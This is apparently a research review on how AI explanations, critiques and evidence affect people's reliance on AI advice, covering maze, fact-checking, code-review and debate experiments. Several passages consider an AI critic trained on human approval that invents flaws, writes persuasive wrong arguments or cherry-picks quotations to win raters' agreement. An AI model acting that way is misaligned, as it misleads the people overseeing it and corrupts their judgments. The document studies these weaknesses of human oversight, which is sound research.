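The behavioural results fit poorly with the idea that the mere presence of a reason is enough to raise agreement. In the MIT Solve experiment, GPT-4's rationales increased agreement with only one of three kinds of recommendation. A reason isn't necessary either. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw two further verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications. When both verdicts matched and the overall advice was wrong, people overrode it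 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they saw only the overall advice. The matching verdicts looked like confirmation, although the researchers had arranged the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts matched.

A bare flag could gain some of the persuasive force of an explained one if a second critic, or a second run of the same critic, repeated it.

### Does fluent writing pass for competence?

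A language model writes equally well about true and false claims, and readers may treat good writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Marusich and colleagues cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people tended to overestimate a language model's accuracy when it explained its answers. They also cite Danry and colleagues (2025), who found that adversarial explanations can persuade people better than accurate explanations or none.

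Marusich and colleagues' own experiment is a more direct test, because its three kinds of explanation supported the same predictions at similar lengths and differed mainly in rhetoric. They predicted that more persuasive writing would lower accuracy, but it did not do so significantly. An exploratory analysis gave tentative evidence that the more persuasive versions made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The extremely persuasive texts also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put some readers on their guard, so the experiment provides little evidence about the calm, expert-sounding explanations a trained critic would write.

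Bansal and colleagues varied the quality of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 53% of the people who saw adaptive explanations with highlights chosen by a person found them useful, compared with 38% for highlights chosen by LIME, but the first group's decisions were no more accurate. This is a problem for any method that trains a critic on people's ratings of its critiques, because ratings can improve without decisions improving.

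The MIT Solve result suggests that fluency matters when the question is one of opinion. Screeners can check an application for a prototype, and on that question the rationale had no measurable effect beyond the bare recommendation. They can't look up whether an idea deserves a reviewer's time, so 200 words of confident prose may be the most detailed case they have. Lane and colleagues explain the difference similarly, but their experiment did not vary the quality of the writing, so the role of fluency is their interpretation. Critics' complaints about style, clarity or importance may therefore need more scrutiny than complaints about a crash.

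### Does an explanation tell people where to look?

An explanation also directs attention, so readers may look less closely at what it leaves out. Bansal and colleagues describe a book review that begins warmly and ends badly. The AI wrongly called it positive and highlighted a favourable sentence. Without a second highlight on the negative part, a reader could easily stop too early. Of the participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said that highlights helped them get through the text faster.

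*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarises an experiment in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning rather than on the case. The false two-dot complaint about the "/safedir" program would work the same way. It draws the judge's attention to the line that compares the paths, but a different line makes the complaint false.

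Chen and colleagues' results are evidence against attention as a general cause of over-reliance. Highlighting steers attention more directly than prose does, yet tutors spent longer on a reply with highlighting (11.1 seconds) than on one with only a label (5.9 seconds), and over-reliance did not rise significantly. One plausible reason is that a tutor's reply to a student is short, so there is little outside the highlight to overlook. In that case, attention would matter most in long works such as programs or proofs, where nobody reads every line with equal care.

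None of the three causes accounts for all the results, and the experiments were not designed to separate them. The attention account explains Bansal and colleagues' results on reviews well but the MIT Solve result poorly, while the reverse is true of the fluency account.

### Where the effect did not appear

Explanations did not always make people more willing to accept wrong advice, and one exception is when an explanation contradicts itself. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* lists Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied explanations, sources and inconsistencies in answers from language models, among researchers who found that explanations raise adherence without helping people tell right from wrong. But it also reports that inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on incorrect answers. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier image annotation study in which people became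 suspicious when visual and written explanations contradicted each other. If the written explanation was wrong but the AI's verdict was right, most participants tried to reconcile it with the verdict instead of doubting the verdict.

An inconsistency of this kind is useful only if it occurs more often when the AI is wrong. A critic that gave muddled reasons for its invented flaws would be easier to supervise than one that explained them as smoothly as real ones. Training on human approval may make a critic's reasons clearer without stopping it from inventing flaws. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such training has a similar effect on justifications of answers.

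The book reviews are another exception, where the AI made mistakes on cases that people found easy. In Chen and colleagues' task, by contrast, people working alone made the AI's mistakes half the time, so an explanation mostly adds confidence to an error they might have made anyway. A critic's false alarms about code a rater understands well are like the AI's mistakes on the book reviews, while false alarms about an unfamiliar library are closer to those in Chen and colleagues' task.

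Tutors accepted fewer wrong labels than the online participants overall (66.0% against 74.4%), though these averages include replies judged without a label. This was probably because tutors were generally more reluctant to follow the AI, not because their expertise made them better at spotting its errors. They also rejected more correct labels, and their accuracy without AI was 69.6%, against 71.4% for the online participants.

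Differences in design explain some of the remaining disagreement. Bansal and colleagues gave their comparison group the AI's confidence, already a useful cue, while the comparison groups in the other experiments got only a verdict. Participants in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues learned the right answer after each decision and could adjust, but the used-car buyers never learned it. Most raters of AI outputs don't learn the right answer either, because they are asked to judge cases where nobody has it yet.

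How people use an explanation also depends on how much work it takes to test, which the maze experiments vary directly. Among people in Bansal and colleagues' study who mentioned the explanations, 17% on the review tasks said they used them to check the AI's decision, compared with 2% on the LSAT, where checking meant working through an argument.

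## The effort of checking a justification

The effort of checking a justification is central to how Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain over-reliance in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. A person given AI advice can solve the task alone, check the advice, or just accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, unlike the other two, but the person will be wrong whenever the AI is. People weigh these options, often without being aware of it, and pick the one that seems most worthwhile. Over-reliance should therefore fall if checking becomes easier or if a right answer is worth more.

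The account would explain why explanations had so often failed to help. People can do easy tasks themselves, so an explanation saves them no effort, and the explanation of a hard task is often as hard to check as the task is to do. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and then explained its summary. Checking the explanation took about as much work as reading the passage, and people tended to accept the AI's version.

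### Five maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to vary the difficulty of a task and of its explanation separately. Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to say which one could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in a pilot. Its explanation was a route to the suggested exit. The route was valid when the suggestion was right and went through a wall when it was wrong, so anyone who followed it could catch every mistake.

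In the first experiment, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes (grids of 10, 25 or 50 squares a side). Half saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the route highlighted on the maze. Without the route, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones. The highlighted route made no detectable difference on small or medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted one on medium mazes. On large mazes it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy.

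Another 170 people got the same kind of route as a written list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on). On medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route. In an exploratory comparison, they did no better than people who saw no route. This result bears most closely on critiques, because the written and highlighted routes gave the same information and differed only in how much work they took to use.

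A small third experiment tried to make the AI's mistakes on large mazes as obvious as possible. In one version the highlighting stopped where the route hit a wall, and in another it turned blue from that point on. Nobody who saw the blue version accepted a wrong suggestion, but this group had only 15 people, who saw about three wrong suggestions each, and the researchers compared them mostly with participants from the earlier experiments. The design is also hard to copy outside a simulation, since an AI that could mark where its route broke the rules would already have detected that its answer was wrong.

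In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned either one cent or fifty cents for each right answer on large mazes. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was fifty cents. The highlighted route again reduced over-reliance.

Finally, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people valued an explanation. They offered 76 participants a choice between a maze with only a suggested exit, for 100 credits, and one that also showed a route, for fewer credits. They adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the point where the two options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. A hundred credits were worth ten cents at most, so the ordering matters more than the amounts.

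The evidence on reward is weaker than the evidence on effort. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deliberated for longer but tended to resist the AI less often when it was wrong. This was a trend in a summary score, not a firm result, but it is the opposite of the maze bonus's effect. Perhaps people who are anxious to be right sometimes decide that trusting the AI is safest.

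### Explanations as certificates

Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation can help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their model is a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, it can take exponentially long to work out whether a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link once. The colouring is a *certificate*, and a highlighted route through a maze serves the same purpose.

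The arithmetic shows how much verification can add. Suppose that a person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and solves the problem alone when it isn't. If the AI is right with probability q and the person with probability h, their joint accuracy is

q + (1 − q)h

In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and together they are right 82% of the time. If the person couldn't check the AI's answers and deferred to it in half of their disagreements, their accuracy would fall to 45%, by the formula for random deference in the previous section.

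Fok and Weld also reviewed 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all of these, people and AI together beat either alone. Of the 24 where they judged that the explanations did not allow verification, 21 showed no such gain. The other three did, but people did as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. For multiple-choice questions about long texts, their table counts a fixed rationale as unverifiable and an AI that the person can question as verifiable. That classification may well be correct, but it depends on judgment.

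Under the theory, a check may work in only one direction. A highlighted route that crosses a wall shows that this route fails, but not that no other route reaches the exit. Similarly, if a critic says that "/safedir/../etc/passwd" gets past the path check and the judge sees the program refuse it, the judge has refuted that claim but learned nothing about the folder-name flaw. A critic may also flag a real flaw but give a bad reason for it. A judge who refutes the reason may then drop the flag, or else has to work out the problem from scratch, in which case the explanation saves no time.

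Comparisons are harder to check than single claims. Fok and Weld imagine asking which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They conjecture that showing the route to one exit would help little, while showing the shortest route to each would help a lot. Similarly, when a critic calls something the most serious problem in a program, the judge would need to know about the other problems to agree.

An explanation can be useful, at least for a single decision, even if it doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer. If a critic notices a flaw by pattern-matching and then produces an input that triggers it, the input is just as good evidence as if the critic had used it to find the flaw.

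### When checking is as hard as the task

In some tasks, people cannot verify the AI's answer from the information they have. A defendant's record, for example, cannot confirm that he will reoffend, because the outcome also depends on things the record leaves out. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's advice, and some also read analyses written by a language model. The analyses did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether people saw them all at once or one after another. Fok and Weld's theory and the cost-benefit account both predict no improvement in such tasks.

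The same kind of explanation may be checkable in one task and not in another. In Fok and Weld's examples, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm confirms where Einstein was born, but a highlighted sentence of praise does not show that a film review is positive, as with the book review that misled Bansal and colleagues' AI. Sources can also help without a full argument. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that over-reliance was lower when a language model's answers listed sources, though the model did not explain how the sources supported its answers.

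Effort does not explain every result, however. People ignored the written maze directions, which were too hard to check, so the directions did no harm. But written reasoning made Chen and colleagues' participants accept more wrong labels, and GPT-4's rationales made the MIT Solve screeners reject more entries. A likely reason for the difference is that "left, up, right" contains no argument to persuade anyone, while prose that explains why a tutor's reply was poor can persuade a reader who doesn't check it. So a reasoned explanation can not only fail to make checking easier but also make it seem unnecessary.

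### Whether a finding is worth showing

Developers of code-review tools face the same trade-off each time their system considers posting a comment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI trained a reviewer for its coding model Codex. They wanted it to report findings that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

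P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and C_saved is the cost that a right finding saves. C_verification is the cost to a person of checking the finding, and C_false alarm is the damage that a wrong finding does. Trębacz and colleagues give no values for these terms, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose that a real bug wastes 60 minutes if nobody catches it now, a false alarm wastes 10 minutes on top of the check, and 30% of findings are right. The average finding then saves 18 minutes and loses 7 to false alarms, not counting the time spent checking it.

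| How the judge handles the finding | Saved | Checking | False alarms | Value in minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20-minute check | 18 | 20 | 7 | −9 |
| 5-minute check | 18 | 5 | 7 | +6 |

The critic is equally accurate in both rows, and a quicker check alone changes it from a nuisance to a useful tool. With these figures, a finding is worth showing if the check takes less than 11 minutes. For its findings to be worth showing, the critic needs to be right 43% of the time if a check takes 20 minutes, but only 21% if it takes five.

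This explains why Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall. Because developers bypass a noisy tool, they accepted somewhat more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They also point out that a nitpick, such as a note about a typo in someone's personal research notebook, can have negative value. Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, though a change does not prove the comment was right.

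### When the judge skips the check

The formula assumes that the judge checks every finding and gets the right answer. If a persuasive explanation leads the judge to accept every finding without a check, verification takes no time, but the 10 minutes for a false alarm no longer applies, because it assumed that the judge would discover the alarm was false. A judge who believes a false alarm will rewrite working code or give a good answer a bad rating. If that loses 60 minutes, the value is 18 − 42 = −24. Keeping the 10-minute figure would wrongly give 18 − 7 = +11, better than the five-minute check. Skipping the check is better only if a believed false alarm loses less than about 17 minutes.

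Real judges are somewhere in between, and the formula can be applied to the acceptance rates from the invented example in the section on measurement. Judges there accepted 75% of right flags and 50% of wrong ones when the flags were bare, and 90% and 70% when the flags were explained. If judges take no time to decide, a false alarm wastes 60 minutes when believed and 10 when rejected, and 30% of flags are right, then a bare flag is worth −11 minutes and an explained one about −15. Adding the explanation gains 2.7 minutes on real flaws that judges would otherwise have dismissed and loses 7 on invented ones. If 60% of flags are right, the bare flag is worth +13 minutes and the explained one +14.4, so the explanation helps slightly. The two are worth the same when about 53% of flags are right.

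A rater can overlook the harm of believing a false alarm more easily than a developer, who may find out when the "fixed" code breaks.

The formula also leaves out what happens when the critic reports nothing. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Better justifications would not prevent this over-reliance, because a clean review contains no findings to justify.

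### Making people think first

A designer can make it harder to accept advice without thinking, instead of making the advice easier to check. Researchers call such designs *cognitive forcing functions*. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to run through a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its proposed substitutes by their flavour and carbohydrate content. In one design, people saw the advice only if they clicked for it. In another, they decided first and could change their answer after seeing the advice.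 In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear. The comparison groups saw advice and explanations immediately.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of answers in the comparison groups followed it, compared with 48% with forcing. Only 8% of answers in the comparison groups named the right ingredient, compared with 27% with forcing. People who worked without AI named it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly.

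Forcing did not improve results overall. People found the right ingredient 56% of the time with ordinary explanations and 57% with forcing. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, those averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People rejected more good advice along with the bad. *Raising the Stakes* similarly found that longer deliberation was associated with rejecting more wrong advice and more right advice.

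The forcing designs had other drawbacks. People took about 35 seconds per question on average over the whole study, so a 30-second wait is a large addition. They also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The designs mainly helped people who said they enjoy demanding mental work. Among them, forcing cut agreement with the AI's wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the drop from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant.

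Later tests with language models suggest that the kind of thinking matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people judge whether AI-written drafts were ready to use. Some had to answer short questions about the AI's plan for a draft before reviewing it. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental load. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, although users thought they were more helpful. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse.

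The AI's output was closer to a critique in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026). Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot while a second AI watched for manipulative replies, such as flattery or favouritism towards a brand. People who got no warnings followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time. Warnings shown at the moment of manipulation, with a prompt to reflect, cut this to 53.7%. People who also had to write a response to the warning followed the recommendations 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from either of those rates. The groups of about 30 people were too small to show that the written response did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The paper also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs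 failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

The strictest design for critiques would have raters review the whole answer before they see any flags. That would take a lot of time, since McAleese and colleagues' contractors needed around fifty minutes for each answer, and a critique is supposed to spare them some of that work. A lighter version would show the bare flag first, ask the rater to say what is wrong with the flagged line, and only then reveal the critic's reason. None of these experiments tested that order.

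Asking raters to record their own judgment first could also make them stick to a mistake. A rater who has written that the "/safedir" check is fine may be slower to accept the true explanation of why it isn't. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate, evidence and confidence before seeing a language model's output, but it leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a wrong first answer.

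## Verdicts, reasoning and evidence compared in fact-checking

An AI fact-checker typically gives a verdict on a claim, the reasoning behind it and quotations from its sources. Researchers can show people any of these without the others, so fact-checking offers the most direct comparisons between bare flags, reasoned explanations and checkable justifications. In the most detailed comparison, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one checker and showed different raters different parts of its output.

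### How the checker reaches a verdict

The checker is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues trained on worked examples by skilled human fact-checkers. It takes one sentence at a time and works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It picks the most relevant quotations and lists them with their sources.
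4. It explains, claim by claim, what the quotations show, and gives each claim a verdict.
5. It gives the sentence an overall verdict, which is "accurate" only if every claim is.

For a sentence that calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C, for example, it might quote one page that gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another that gives the content of 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg.

A program then discards any output that contains a quotation not found word for word in the search results, or an explanation that cites no quotation. The checker therefore can't show raters an invented quotation, though it can still choose an unhelpful one or misread it.

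The checker's answers vary between runs, so Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence. On average, about 33 outputs passed the rules. The most common verdict among these became the checker's verdict, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the checker's confidence. Among the outputs with that verdict, raters saw the one that scored highest with a reward model trained on fact-checkers' preferences. When the majority was wrong, raters therefore read the most appealing available argument for the wrong answer.

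### Ten groups of raters and 280 hard sentences

The checker beat people overall, but not on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Using people's majority verdict on those sentences and the checker's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off on the same data, so the gain might be a little smaller on new sentences.

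These sentences are also a good test of assistance, because raters who simply gave way to the checker more often would become less accurate.

Jain and colleagues recruited ten groups of about 72 people each, with nobody in more than one group. All of them could do their own research online. The groups saw:

- no AI help
- the checker's search queries and results only
- the search results and the selected quotations ("evidence alone")
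- one of six combinations of verdict, reasoning and confidence, from a bare overall verdict to the full output
- a "debate", which set two full outputs without confidence scores side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not

Whenever raters saw the reasoning, they also saw the quotations. The interface warned them that the quotations were genuine but might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

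### When the checker was right and when it was wrong

| What raters saw | Accuracy, checker right | Accuracy, checker wrong | Accuracy, all 280 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Evidence alone | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.)

Evidence alone was the only aid that significantly raised overall accuracy. It added eight points when the checker was right and made no significant difference when the checker was wrong. Verdicts with reasoning helped most when the checker was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. On the checker's mistakes, they turned about one in six judgments from right to wrong, which cancelled most of the gain from the cases the checker got right. Raters who saw the full output, including the confidence score, were right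 84% of the time when the checker was right, but they still did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

A bare verdict helped when the checker was right, and accuracy fell, though not significantly, when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues report p-values for this set of conditions that start just above 0.054. When a confidence score accompanied the verdict, the harm was significant (p = 0.042). The difference between those two results could easily be chance, so we can't conclude that a bare verdict is safe.

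Neither search results alone nor the debate made a significant difference to raters' accuracy, whether the checker was right or wrong. The debate group had the lowest overall accuracy of the ten groups, 64.9%, though this was not significantly below the unaided group's. Raters in the debate group had about twice as much text to read as those in any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained the checker to argue for an assigned side.

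Evidence alone probably helps because it leaves out the checker's mistakes. The checker can find the right pages and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, and a rater who sees only the quotations can draw a better one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, without checking whether the quotations were sound.

The evidence-alone group also didn't see the checker's verdict or reasoning, so what it received was not a critique. The closest equivalent from a critic would be a flag with a quotation and no explanation. Jain and colleagues didn't test that combination, since they always included reasoning when they showed a verdict with quotations.

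Every form of help made raters slower, and search results and evidence were among the slowest. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for 80% accuracy. Unlike the bonus in the maze experiments, it didn't reduce over-reliance on reasoning with verdicts. With a bonus, unaided raters did slightly better on the sentences the checker got wrong, and the advantage of evidence over no help shrank to 3.5 points, which was not significant.

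### What changed after practice

Jain and colleagues then opened the evidence-alone version to all previous participants. With a majority vote on the hard sentences and the checker's verdict on the rest, accuracy was 91.3%, significantly above the 89.3% with unaided raters. But the unaided ratings came from the first wave, when the raters were new to the task.

A third wave, which collected new unaided ratings for comparison, suggests that much of the gain came from practice. Unaided raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the full output with confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Majority votes, combined with the checker's verdicts on the easier sentences, were 90.3% accurate without help and 90.5% accurate with evidence.

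The raters may have learned to find on their own what the checker had been finding for them. Some of the improvement may also have come from which raters chose to return. Either way, the better raters no longer benefited from the evidence, but a persuasive full output could still mislead them. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers will have to keep adapting the help to the people who use it. Some of the researchers have since left Google DeepMind to continue the work at a nonprofit, Sampura Research, with an initial $11 million grant.

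### Passages against explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible, and half were false. One group saw only the claim. The others also saw either ten Wikipedia paragraphs picked by a search tool, a short GPT-3.5 explanation based on those paragraphs, both, or two GPT-3.5 explanations that argued opposite sides. The single explanation gave the right verdict 78% of the time.

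| What people saw | Accuracy, explanation right | Accuracy, explanation wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with passages (73%) and with an explanation (74%), but they spent two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with an explanation. Much of the time was saved because people didn't check the explanation. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many said an explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

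People who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a true claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed the claim.

Showing people both sides made them less likely to accept the wrong answer, but also less likely to accept the right one. They mostly chose whichever side seemed stronger, and GPT-3.5 could write a good case for either. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. The supporting explanation repeated that he was third, while the opposing one correctly put him fifth. A reader without the source can choose between them only by the writing.

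Each condition had only 16 people, so the figures for wrong explanations are imprecise, but later work with a newer model found similar results. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as a study's location or its main finding. The researchers made about 30% of the answers false, using plausible details written by GPT-OSS 20B. One group saw the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by the same model.

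| What people saw | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Seconds per correct judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but people given explanations caught significantly fewer of the false answers. If exactly 30% of the answers were false, the table implies that they accepted about 60% of the false ones, compared with about 26% for people given the article and 19% for people given the paragraphs. They also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did, although they rated the explanations no more trustworthy than the other groups rated the paragraphs or the article.

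### Evidence one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Show me the evidence*. Their 208 participants checked eight claims with a system based on Qwen2.5 14B, which was wrong on half of them. Everyone saw the system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two documents that the system had used. One group also got an explanation of the verdict that cited parts of the documents. Another got an explanation of how parts of the evidence raised or lowered the system's certainty, and the third got no explanation.

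Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They used wrong predictions 35.5% of the time with no explanation, 39.5% with the verdict explanation and 32.1% with the uncertainty explanation. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies of systems that linked to sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Some participants used the documents to catch errors in the explanations. But explanations also made participants less likely to open every document: 83% of those without an explanation did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with one. Participants who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence.

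The result contradicts the other studies less than it seems to. Warren and colleagues' comparison group already had a verdict, so the experiment measured only what prose adds to a verdict when the evidence is at hand. Each participant saw only four wrong verdicts, and the study could have missed an increase of a few points. Participants could also answer "do more research", which is easier than calling the AI wrong and is often not an option for raters. In early testing, when the question was simply whether a claim was true, people read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question and set a five-minute limit for each claim to make participants consider the AI's output.

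### Why the results differ

The next table separates sensitivity (d') from a tendency to agree with the AI (a lower c), using the signal detection formulas on each study's published averages. For people who saw no verdict, agreement means reaching the same answer as the AI on their own.

| Study and support | Agreed, AI right | Agreed, AI wrong | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues: evidence alone | 79% | 36% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
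| Jain and colleagues: evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | 55% | 0.95 | −0.60 |
| Si and colleagues: passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Si and colleagues: explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Irons and colleagues: paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Irons and colleagues: explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.16 |
| Warren and colleagues: verdict and documents | 73% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
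| Warren and colleagues: the same, with a verdict explanation | 76% | 39% | 0.98 | −0.22 |

These figures are rough because they pool people and items and count every error on a case the AI got wrong as agreement with it. But in all four studies, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI and did not improve their ability to tell when it was right from when it was wrong. The increase in agreement was largest in Irons and colleagues' study and smallest in Warren and colleagues', where it was not significant.

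**How hard the cases were.** In each of the first three studies, compared with evidence or passages, explanations helped less when the AI was right than they hurt when it was wrong. To match evidence or passages, explanations would need an AI that was right about 74% of the time in Jain and colleagues' study, 70% in Si and colleagues' and 74% in Irons and colleagues', assuming people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI. On the 280 hard sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time, so people did better with evidence. Jain and colleagues found some signs that fuller help worked better on sentences where the checker was more confident, but on those the checker alone did better than the people it was helping.

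Difficulty also varied within Irons and colleagues' study. For simple answers, such as a place name, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations, and slightly but not significantly more accurate than those with the three paragraphs. A few quotations can show where a study took place, but checking a summary of its threats and recommendations may require most of the article.

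**Who chose the evidence.** Jain and colleagues' checker chose its own quotations, but raters could see the search results and look further. Si and colleagues' search tool ranked Wikipedia paragraphs by relevance to the claim, without arguing for a verdict. It found everything needed to check the claim 81.5% of the time, and people were less accurate when something was missing. Irons and colleagues' tool searched for wording like that of the answer, so for a false answer it fetched the text that most resembled it. The three paragraphs people saw didn't always settle the matter, which may be why they rejected some true answers. Warren and colleagues took their documents from a dataset built around claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed, and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable.

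**What the explanation cited.** Warren and colleagues' explanations pointed to particular parts of two documents that the reader could open beside them. Irons and colleagues told their model to justify the answer, true or false, and readers had no article to compare it with. The instructions told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they expected an independent check but mostly got an advocate. (The model sometimes argued against a false answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations.)

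Si and colleagues' results suggest that citations aren't enough to help people catch a wrong explanation. On claims where the explanation was wrong, people who had both the passages and an explanation citing them were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. The passages came to ten paragraphs of nearly 190 words each, far more than a rater can check at a glance.

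### Quotations chosen to fit a verdict

In all these studies the evidence came from a search tool, from researchers or from a model that wasn't trying to deceive. A critic that has learned to win raters' approval might choose its quotations differently. Warren and colleagues warn that evidence that is cherry-picked or taken out of context could be highly persuasive. Their participants seemed fairly alert to such evidence, but they had only two documents to read, and it would be harder to notice in longer or more complex ones.

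One of the eight claims came from evidence misused in this way. A meme claimed that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The original passage applied this only to badly placed windmills and added that one on a good site could generate that much within three years. DeepMind's rule that quotations must match their source word for word would stop invented quotations but would not catch one cut short like this, so a rater would still need to read the text around the quoted words.

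Quotations also can't show that something is absent from a source, so a rater who is told that a summary contains an invented detail has to trust the critic or search the whole text. In an example from Si and colleagues, GPT-3.5 assessed the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. It correctly explained that the passages listed several tours but didn't support eleven. One participant, who also had the passages, found no mention of eleven tours and still judged the claim true.

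Debate is appealing as a way to train AI systems partly because a second AI arguing the other side might expose selective evidence. The results so far are mixed. In some comparisons, Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations lowered people's accuracy when the AI was right by as many points as they raised it when the AI was wrong, and Jain and colleagues' debate did not help. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged AI debates about fictional cases. In one case, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence reached the right verdict, compared with four of the 16 who didn't. But none of the kinds of reasoning judges relied on protected them from the biases the experiment tested.

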